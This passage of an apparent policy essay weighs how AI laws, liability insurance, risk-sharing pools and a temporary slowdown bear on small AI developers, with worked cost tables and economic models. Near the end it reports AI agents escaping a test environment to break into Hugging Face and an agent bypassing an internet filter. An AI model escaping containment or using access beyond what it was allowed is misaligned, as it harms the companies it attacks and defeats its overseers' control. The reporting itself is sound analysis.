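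Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For startups, she is mostly right. Postponing a one-off cost of €330,000 doesn't make it much smaller, and small firms already had most of the privileges that the Omnibus gave to larger ones. EU governments also have an extra year, until August 2027, to set up their sandboxes, so a company using one to prepare a hiring tool may have only four months before the duties begin.

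The delay could even favour established firms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. An established company could keep selling its old hiring tool without complying, while a rival that launched one after the duties began would have to comply from the start. This advantage may not last long, because companies often update AI products and a significant design change would bring the old tool under the Act.

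### The startups' case and the charge of regulatory capture

Startups were among the loudest opponents of SB 1047. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each organised a letter against the bill that more than a hundred startups signed, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. That article is an opinion piece that also opposed the bill. Critics objected to elaborate safety procedures and to making developers liable when other people misused their models.

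Like universities, nearly all of those startups fell below the bill's cost threshold, and the greater risk to them was its effect on the companies whose models they used. Andrew Ng argued that California should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. That might have protected the supply of models, but it wouldn't necessarily have been cheaper for startups. The EU's high-risk rules, which regulate applications, apply to a five-person company that sells hiring software even if it has never trained a large model.

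The complaint about later laws is more about their number. If 20 states passed different AI laws and the table's startup with $5 million in revenue spent $10,000 on advice about each, it would pay $200,000, or 4 per cent of its revenue, even if every state exempted it. A single federal law would reduce this cost. Identical state thresholds would too, because one calculation of training compute would show whether the startup was exempt in every state.

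Some critics think large AI companies support regulation because it will keep out rivals. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Sam Altman and Microsoft have called for AI oversight, and warns that regulation is often a barrier to entrepreneurs.

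The $50 billion company in the table shows how the incentive could work. Compliance costs it $50.5 million a year. If the rule kept out a rival that would have taken 1 per cent of the company's sales, and the company makes a 20 per cent profit on those sales, it would keep $100 million in profit that it would otherwise have lost, so it would gain from the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

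A company can use regulation to exclude rivals only if the rule burdens them, and a law with a generous size exemption doesn't. SB 53 places almost no burden on a competitor with $5 million in revenue. It wouldn't stop one with $600 million either, since compliance costs of $2 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of revenue. The licensing agency that Altman suggested to a Senate committee in 2023 would suit an established company better, because the company could keep selling its approved models while a newcomer waited for approval. Anthropic's proposal would cover Anthropic and spare most of its smaller rivals, so exclusion is an unlikely motive for the proposal's threshold.

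The companies' record on SB 1047 also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Anthropic offered only qualified support after legislators had amended it. Large companies may have more influence later, when officials need experts to advise them on writing technical standards, because startups can rarely spare an engineer to sit on a committee. Asking who would have to comply and how long a new competitor would have to wait is a better way to judge whether a rule is worth having than looking at a company's motive.

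### How costs reach exempt firms

Supporters of the frontier laws reply that the laws' compute and revenue thresholds already exempt small developers. Costs can still reach an exempt firm through its customers, suppliers or investors.

A large customer may demand proof that a small supplier's product meets the customer's own legal duties. Mills notes that under the AI Act, businesses that use AI systems can't transfer their compliance risk to the seller. If a startup has 40 business customers and each sends a questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, answering them all takes one employee about five months. A large seller can give every customer the same file. The best evidence that regulation can hurt small suppliers through their customers comes from the websites that dropped such suppliers after GDPR, because the websites made that choice and it had little to do with whether the suppliers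 could afford to comply.

Contracts can also pass costs from a model's developer to its customers. A developer worried about lawsuits might require a startup to monitor its users, or to pay the developer's damages if a user causes harm. A startup with $5 million in revenue couldn't pay a $100 million claim, so the promise would protect the developer very little. But the startup might still lose the contract if it refused to sign. SB 1047 would have given developers more reason to demand such terms than SB 53 does, because SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents.

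A startup that runs an openly published model on rented computers avoids these contracts and can change the model without permission. If legal risk led Meta or another developer to stop publishing new models, the startup would have to keep using an old one, find a foreign one or pay for access to a closed one. Suppose this raised its annual bill from $200,000 to $1 million. If the startup had $5 million in revenue, the extra $800,000 would be a heavier burden than all the compliance costs in the table, even though no law mentioned the startup. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI laws lead developers to stop publishing models.

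Investors may worry that an exempt startup will lose its exemption if it succeeds, and they do react to laws before those laws take effect. According to INFORMS, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that deals in European companies selling to consumers fell after the EU adopted GDPR in 2016, two years before anyone had to comply. A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found a 19.2 per cent relative fall in funding rounds with American investors and no European ones in the European industries most dependent on data. American investors also became less likely to lead a round, which matters because the lead investor usually does most of the vetting of a young company.

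How much investors should fear an AI law depends on what it would do to a successful company. Suppose a startup has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a $10 billion company and will otherwise be worth nothing, so it is worth about $500 million today. If it would pay $2 million a year for compliance over 20 years, but only if it succeeded, the expected cost would be 5 per cent of $40 million, or $2 million. That is 0.4 per cent of the startup's value. A 30 per cent chance that a future law would forbid its product would cut that value by $150 million. An investor who did this calculation would hardly react to a law like SB 53, but might refuse to fund a company whose product could fall under a ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

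## How liability insurance is priced and whom the price favours

Insurance can also pass the cost of AI liability on to small firms. Liability insurance pays the people a policyholder harms, up to an agreed limit. Business customers often refuse to deal with a supplier without proof of cover, and several scholars want governments to require AI developers to buy liability insurance. The burden of such a rule on small developers would depend on how insurers calculate the price.

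### Three parts of a premium

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to carry $500 million of cover, and an insurer thinks each developer has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a loss that large. The expected loss per developer is $500,000 a year, ignoring smaller claims.

An insurer that charged only this amount would need a thousand years of premiums to pay one claim. An insurer therefore keeps capital in reserve, and the investors who supply it want a return for putting it at risk. If the insurer holds 20 per cent of the limit, or $100 million, and investors want 10 per cent a year, the client pays a capital charge of $10 million a year. The insurer also has to assess the client by reading its safety documents, testing its models and questioning its engineers. In this example, the assessment costs $1 million a year, whatever the limit.

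The premium is then

pL + chL + A,

where L is the limit, p the yearly chance of a full loss, h the share of the limit that the insurer holds as capital, c the yearly cost of that capital, and A the cost of assessment. The table applies the formula to a developer with $20 billion in revenue and one with $20 million. A real premium would also include commissions and profit.

| Developer and cover | Expected loss | Capital charge | Assessment | Premium | Share of revenue |
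|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion firm, $500 million of cover | $500,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $11.5 million | 0.06% |
| $20 million firm, $500 million of cover | $500,000 | $10 million | $1 million | $11.5 million | 57.5% |
| $20 million firm, $10 million of cover | $10,000 | $200,000 | $1 million | $1.21 million | 6% |

The same cover costs both firms the same amount, so the small firm pays about a thousand times as much relative to its revenue. Cutting the cover to $10 million removes most of the burden, but further cuts would save little because the assessment then makes up more than four-fifths of the premium.

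The capital charge on $500 million of cover is twenty times the expected loss, which weakens the reward for safety. A developer that halved its chance of an accident would save only $250,000, about 2 per cent of its premium. If it persuaded the insurer to hold capital equal to 10 per cent of the limit instead of 20, it would save $5 million. A developer may therefore save more by making its risk easier to predict than by making it smaller, unless the insurer holds less capital when the risk falls.

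An insurer can hold less than the full limit because its clients are unlikely to claim in the same year. If it had five such clients and their accidents were independent, capital for one full claim would equal 20 per cent of the combined limits, and the chance of two claims in a year would be about 1 in 100,000. With 50 clients, it could hold enough for two claims, which is 4 per cent of the combined limits, and the premium would fall to $3.5 million.

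This method suits AI developers poorly, because there are few large ones and many small ones build on the same models. If one flaw could hit all five clients at once, a careful insurer would hold the whole $500 million for each, and the premium would rise to $51.5 million. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a single model failure could cause thousands of related losses, and that no insurer has credibly priced this risk.

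Regulators also influence how much capital insurers hold. European insurers must be able to survive a year's foreseeable risks with 99.5 per cent confidence, so they should fail no more than once in 200 years. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such rules force insurers to study rare catastrophes that other firms neglect. The example suggests a limit to this argument, because a loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance is rarer than the test requires insurers to survive. On a literal reading, an insurer with only one such client could hold no capital against that loss.

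### Why large firms may pay less, or more

One way large developers can lower their premiums is to bear the first part of any loss themselves. If the $20 billion firm agreed to pay the first $100 million, a promise the small firm couldn't make, its insurer would cover only the next $400 million, and the premium would fall by about $2.1 million.

A large company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that Google and Microsoft already have captives. He predicts that if insurers exclude AI catastrophes, the largest developers will rely on captives while smaller rivals go without cover or pay "exorbitant premiums". No published figures appear to compare what large and small AI developers pay for the same cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup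 that sells AI insurance, but he did the research before joining and the company didn't fund it.

A large client has bargaining power because it can reject a high quote and self-insure. It probably has better paperwork too, since SB 53 already requires the biggest developers to publish safety documents that an insurer can use in its assessment. Halving the assessment cost would save either firm $500,000, but the small firm would have to write the documents first.

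A long record without claims should lower the price of cover for common accidents, such as a chatbot's wrong advice, but insurers can learn very little from it about rare disasters. A developer with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of causing a disaster has a 99 per cent chance of ten clean years, and one with a 1 per cent risk has a 90 per cent chance. An insurer would therefore be wrong to give an established firm a large discount on catastrophe cover for its clean record.

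Insurers also have reasons to charge the largest developers more. Their models are more capable and more people use them, and some of these developers have poor records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an insurer put the $20 billion firm's yearly risk at 1 per cent, required $5 billion of cover and spent $5 million on the assessment, the premium would be $155 million, still less than 0.8 per cent of revenue. The premium would have to reach $1.21 billion to match the 6 per cent of revenue that the small firm pays for $10 million of cover.

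Insurers' uncertainty could favour either smaller or larger developers. According to Trout's 2025 paper, experienced insurers charge more when they know less about a risk. When several insurers bid for a client, the lowest bid often comes from the one that has most underestimated the danger, and the extra charge protects against this. A startup might pay the surcharge because nobody has studied its unusual product, and a leading laboratory might pay it because its new model can do things that no earlier model could.

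### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurers wrote most business policies before generative AI became common, so the policies neither include nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks are in this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Silent cover costs nothing extra, but it leads to disputes, and insurers can remove it at renewal.

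In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what they remove from general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes coverage only for that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

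CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. But insurers with permission to exclude AI may not be doing so. AIG, for example, adopts the standard forms automatically. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expected insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but said it might take until renewals to learn how widely. In cyber insurance, AI exclusions were still uncommon in December, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the law firm Stewarts. The firm also warns that a developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover attacks its agent makes on other companies.

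Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes one from Berkley that applies to claims arising from AI use or development "by any person or entity". Read literally, this could leave a small accounting firm without cover for a claim arising from a supplier's use of AI. Courts usually interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but the firm might have to sue its insurer to benefit.

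New policies that explicitly cover AI have low limits. CSIS puts the maximum at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, a spokesman told the Journal. OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars' worth, but cover on that scale doesn't exist.

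The shortage of very large policies hurts big developers first, but they have other sources of money, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Policies of about $10 million matter more to a small firm, and some are coming onto the market. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a product that Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It covers losses from AI agents that exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe output, including misdirected payments and some claims for injury or discrimination. Cowbell designed it for businesses that use agents, so it may not suit a startup that trains models.

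A lack of insurance can effectively prohibit an activity. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers lost $32.5 billion and quickly restricted terrorism cover. Trout recounts that bank loans often required this insurance, so major construction projects and commercial aviation stalled until the government stepped in. CSIS argues that for many businesses, and perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is too strong as a general rule, since startups take many uninsured risks.

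A compulsory insurance law could cause the same problem if it required more cover than insurers sell. The $500 million in the example is reportedly more than OpenAI can buy. Requiring that much now would stop even a careful developer from operating, unless it could use its own assets or a captive insurer. Insurers could probably offer more in time. Trout's 2025 paper estimates that the companies with the most cover, in any industry, have no more than $20 billion across all their policies.

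The Trump administration has not settled who would pay for AI liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, its AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose information, as *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported. This recommendation may be a useful correction to the earlier approach. David Sacks, a member of the task force, had suggested that an insurer might sometimes deny cover to a company's executives over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives would then have a reason to discourage such reports.

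### Insurers in place of auditors

Gabriel Weil, now at the University of Houston, wants to make insurers responsible for checking AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would instead hire their own independent assessors. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil objects that an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. He compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers could shop around for a favourable rating.

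Under his plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurers would judge how safe each developer was from its training compute, test results and how widely it deployed its models. Insurers would lose money on claims if they underpriced the risk and lose clients if they overpriced it. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would prompt a fresh assessment.

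Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he thinks the arrangement still works because faulty appliances usually hurt the people who buy them. An AI accident may injure people who never chose the product, so customers put less pressure on the developer.

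His comparison with auditors is persuasive for fairly frequent accidents but, as he acknowledges, weaker for catastrophes. An insurer that could never pay for a disaster has no more at stake in preventing it than an auditor does. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also expects many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, to reduce the extreme risks.

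Weil answers the complaint about cost by saying that if a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, "that is the system working". This would be right if the premium mostly reflected expected harm. In the example, the small firm pays $1.21 million for $10 million of cover, but the expected loss within that limit is $10,000 a year. If the premium closed a firm whose work was worth $500,000 a year to society, the law would have over-deterred it. But if the firm could cause a $10 billion disaster with the same probability, the expected harm would be $10 million a year, and society would gain from closing it.

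The article is mainly about frontier companies that raise tens of billions of dollars, and it proposes no separate rule for small developers. But the minimum cover it proposes would vary with circumstances, which leaves room for such a rule.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual example of compulsory insurance against a rare disaster. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying nuclear liability rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the frontier model's developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

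The cap is meant to keep premiums affordable. At the earlier percentages, $20 billion of cover would cost the firm with $20 billion in revenue about $421 million a year, or 2.1 per cent of that revenue. Cover of $200 billion would cost about $4.2 billion, or 21 per cent, if insurers offered that much. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. People who think leading laboratories should do less would see this as an argument for a higher cap.

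Making only the model's developer liable could help small firms. A startup that rented a frontier model would owe nothing for a critical occurrence and wouldn't need to insure against one. If the developer raised its prices to cover the premium, it would spread the cost over all its customers. But the rule could also lead companies to publish fewer open models, as Fei-Fei Li feared SB 1047 would.

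Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to new developers, but cites scholars who expect AI to become a natural monopoly anyway. That prediction would do little to reassure small developers, and basing a law on it is risky because the law could help create the monopoly.

His claim that insurers can estimate rare risks is better supported. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which he says was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. Insurers and the industry's own safety body also inspected plants. When one utility ignored warnings, the safety body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

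The comparison has limits. Reactor operators were large utilities that used fairly similar equipment under detailed federal regulation, and a five-person startup could never have become one. Trout credits insurers with much of the improvement in nuclear safety, but regulators were working on the same problem, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

Nuclear law also divides the cost of an accident among several payers. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). It also lets the government collect payments from the operators of every licensed reactor after an accident at any one of them. In Europe, the Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from a group of states (*Unbounded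 Harms, Bounded Law* (2026)). This €1.5 billion would cover most accidents but only a fraction of a disaster on the scale that worries AI researchers.

### The cyber precedent

Schwarcz and Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches. Companies usually didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often they happened. Early policies mainly covered breaches of personal data because state laws required companies to disclose those. Attackers also changed their methods, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

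Insurers assessed clients with long questionnaires that missed important details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly. They avoided more intrusive checks because they might have lost customers. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and spending more on security seldom lowered them. Lawyers whom insurers hired after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of written records to avoid helping a future plaintiff, so insurers didn't learn which safeguards had failed.

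These problems should be at least as serious for AI. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation accounted for most of the AI incidents it examined, while lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Such data can help an insurer price a copyright claim, but not estimate the chance that an agent will damage a power grid.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second form of identification at login. He adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. He argues that even crude premiums would rise with a company's level of activity, which would slow the race between developers.

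A premium based only on activity contributes to over-deterrence because it discourages safe and dangerous work alike. It might still favour small firms. If an insurer charged every developer the large firm's rate of about 0.06 per cent of revenue, the $20 million firm would pay only $11,500. The insurer could charge that little only if the assessment were cheap and the cover modest, or if larger clients subsidised the small firm. Assessing each developer properly would reward safety better but cost small developers much more.

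Trout (2025) tries to explain why insurance reduced harm in some industries and not in others. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and safety requirements prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. This is most likely when firms already take too little care, for example because they are racing their rivals or underestimate rare disasters. Trout finds these conditions in frontier AI for catastrophes that injure outsiders, but much less for ordinary product failures, where customers already punish careless firms.

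He therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover, from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. They couldn't satisfy the law with captives. Schwarcz and Wolff's objections apply less to this design than to ordinary commercial cover, because developers couldn't switch to a less demanding insurer, and an insurer with a handful of clients could study each one closely. Legislators would still have to trust that the insurer knew which safeguards worked.

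The proposal would spare most small developers, but it might therefore exempt the firms least able to compensate victims. Trout thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion claim, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He considered the position of OpenAI and Anthropic less clear, but his figures for them date from mid-2025, and both have grown enormously since.

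### Making rivals share the bill

Developers could also insure one another without a commercial insurer. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes shared residual liability for frontier AI companies. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from its computing and AI revenue. Friedman hopes this would lead competitors to monitor each other and share safety methods, because each would lose money from another's accident.

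Suppose a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the responsible firm can pay $40 billion. Four other firms must cover the remaining $60 billion. Friedman's formula assigns them 50, 40, 9 and 1 per cent of the risk, so they pay $30 billion, $24 billion, $5.4 billion and $600 million. Even the smallest payment would destroy a company with $200 million in revenue that had done nothing wrong. The formula scales payments to risk, which usually rises with a firm's size, but it doesn't guarantee that a firm can afford its share.

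A cap on each payment would solve this, but it would leave some victims unpaid. The scheme is modelled on the American funds that pay the customers of failed insurers, and those funds generally limit what a member owes in any year. Legislators would also have to decide which companies belong. A startup just outside the group would have a strong reason to stay out, like the French firms with 49 employees.

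*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer for frontier companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Rune Kvist co-founded the insurance startup that employs Trout, so the proposal comes from people with a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout notes elsewhere that, under existing law, such a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. But its largest members could favour standards that they already met and a newcomer couldn't afford, and that wouldn't look arbitrary.

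### Designs that would spare small developers

The table compares what the $20 million firm would pay under different rules, using the earlier assumptions. It also assumes that a cheap assessment costs $50,000, and that an industry pool provides $10 million of cover and charges every member 0.0575 per cent of revenue, the unrounded rate the large firm pays in the first example.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share of revenue | Who pays for larger losses or missing premiums |
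|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million of cover for every developer | $11.5 million | 57.5% | Victims, above $500 million |
| The same, but the state pays losses above $50 million | $2.05 million | 10.3% | Taxpayers |
| $10 million of cover | $1.21 million | 6% | Victims, above $10 million |
| $10 million of cover with a cheap assessment | $260,000 | 1.3% | Victims, above $10 million |
| Industry pool | $11,500 | 0.06% | Larger members subsidise the premium; victims lose above $10 million |
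| Exemption | Nothing | 0% | Victims, once the firm's assets run out |

Scaling the required cover to exposure is the simplest improvement, but exposure could be measured in several ways. If the limit depended on revenue, a small company with a dangerous model would need little insurance. If it depended on the harm the model could do, someone would have to assess the model first, and a harmless startup might pay for an assessment to show it needed almost no cover.

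A standard questionnaire or a public test could reduce that expense. In the table, this saves the small firm almost a million dollars a year, much more than any further cut in the limit would. It also brings back the shallow checks that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise. Such checks may be acceptable for a company that adds software to another firm's model, because the model's developer has already had a full assessment.

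Industry pools make insurance cheap for small members by charging large ones more. If 100 small firms each paid $11,500 for cover that cost $1.21 million per firm, the larger members would have to pay the remaining $120 million or so. Six companies with $20 billion each in revenue could do this with 0.1 per cent of that revenue. They would probably ask for strict entry rules, since they would be paying for the newcomers' accidents.

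State backing helps most when the required limit is high. The $50 million threshold in the table saves the small firm and the $20 billion firm $9.45 million each, although the larger firm hardly needs the help. The government could charge for its guarantee or offer it only to small developers. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, but introduce it in stages. A cheap guarantee would weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because they would expect taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents.

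Legislators could exempt small firms from an insurance requirement or limit it to certain uses of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* takes the second approach, with compulsory cover for some applications and strict liability for some harms. Either exemption could protect the university group in the opening case, which has no sales income to pay a premium. An exempt startup might still have to buy insurance to win customers, but it could choose how much.

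The hardest case is a small laboratory whose efficient model is found to have dangerous capabilities. The laboratory probably couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, so exempting it from compulsory insurance would remove cover where victims need it most. But if the law required cover, the laboratory would have to find $1 million for an assessment before it earned anything, and it would have to stop if no insurer would accept the risk.

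## The case for a temporary slowdown

If a small laboratory stops developing a dangerous model because nobody will insure it, society may lose nothing of value. Supporters of a temporary slowdown apply the same reasoning to the largest developers. If advanced AI could do enormous harm to people who have no say in its development, and developers would pay for only a fraction of that harm, developers will move faster than they should. A law that slows them down then corrects under-deterrence. It may also stop some valuable work, but supporters accept that loss in exchange for the delay.

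Supporters of a slowdown also point out that a delay is easier to undo than a catastrophe. A society that postpones a technology for a year can still build it afterwards, and will know more about it by then, but it may not get a second chance if it loses control of a superintelligence.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if

Δp × L > B,

where Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the delay brings about, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and B is the value of the benefits that people receive late.

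Suppose advanced AI would provide $3 trillion of benefits a year, so a one-year delay would cost about that much, and suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or roughly eight years of world output. If safety researchers used the extra year to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the expected saving would be $10 trillion, leaving society a net gain of $7 trillion. The delay would break even if it cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

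| Case | Fall in risk | Loss from catastrophe | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 point | $1,000 trillion | $3 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Researchers learn little in the year | 0.1 points | $1,000 trillion | $3 trillion | −$2 trillion |
| Smaller catastrophe | 1 point | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | −$2 trillion |
| More valuable AI | 1 point | $1,000 trillion | $15 trillion | −$12 trillion + $7 trillion = −$5 trillion |
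| Catastrophe that ends humanity, valued at ten times as much | 1 point | $10,000 trillion | $3 trillion | $97 trillion |

The condition depends on how much the delay would reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe, although people on both sides usually argue about the likelihood itself. If the risk is 50 per cent and another year of research wouldn't change it, a temporary delay does little more than postpone the risk by a year, though a permanent ban might make sense.

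Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. In terms of the condition, his argument implies that Δp was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. He gives no estimate of Δp, and nobody has a reliable one.

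The best length for a delay depends on how quickly the benefit of each additional year shrinks. In the original example, suppose a second year would lower the risk by another 0.5 percentage points and a third by 0.2. The second year would save $5 trillion and cost $3 trillion. The third would also cost $3 trillion but save only $2 trillion, so the delay should last two years.

Developers would choose differently. Like the judgment-proof company described earlier, they can lose only what they own, so they would weigh the profit lost by waiting against only a tiny part of the possible harm. A company that waits alone also reduces the risk less than if all companies waited, because its rivals continue.

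### Economic models of waiting

The break-even condition assumes the risk is known. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT studied a society that learns about the risk over time. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They found that adoption should normally start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

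Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is harmful, and that if it is, there is a 50 per cent chance each year that the harm becomes apparent. After two years without trouble, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to 2.7 per cent, so it makes sense to use it more widely. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. Companies that don't pay for all the damage adopt too early. A uniform tax on use helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger varies between industries.

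This supports caution about putting AI in charge of a power grid more than it supports a pause in training. Slow adoption doesn't help if the danger arises inside the developer's laboratory. Two years without an incident with today's AI systems are also little evidence about a much more capable successor, so unless researchers study the danger, society may learn less from waiting than the model assumes.

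Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared growth with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. People should continue as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones put v at about 6 for the United States today. It increases as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them.

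With annual growth of 10 per cent and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, people should stop using AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and runs a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society stops after about four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer and run a 4.4 per cent risk. Jones found that people should accept much more danger if AI also lengthened their lives.

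Under the same equation, if research during a delay halved the annual risk to 0.5 per cent, the more cautious society could use AI for 11 years and triple its consumption, with a total risk of 5.3 per cent. Safety research would then lead to more use of AI, which is one reason a supporter of the technology might want a delay.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in a model where the risk of extinction rises with AI-driven consumption. If relative risk aversion is above 1, a planner acting for society tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI accelerates growth. At 1 or below, the planner accepts far more risk and responds more to faster growth. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about a slowdown because they value extra wealth differently.

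None of these calculations includes the danger of waiting itself, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds by distinguishing two kinds of hazard. Step hazard comes from making a system more capable and stops during a pause. State hazard comes from already having a system of a given capability, and continues. At any moment it is

w = h(F) × e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability, h(F) is the danger at that level without safeguards, and S is the protection that safety work has built up. Another month of waiting is worthwhile if what researchers learn removes more of the hazard still ahead than the month adds.

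Suppose the remaining path to advanced AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a month's pause for research would remove a fiftieth of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. If existing systems have a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during that month, a laboratory should pause. If the chance is 0.3 per cent, a pause that leaves those systems running does more harm than good. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that the danger from existing systems isn't purely theoretical, so restricting them may matter as much as postponing new ones.

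### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training after that attack. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks in August it suspended training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in another run had bypassed an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

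Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. It links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies. He had two main worries. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with government support, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

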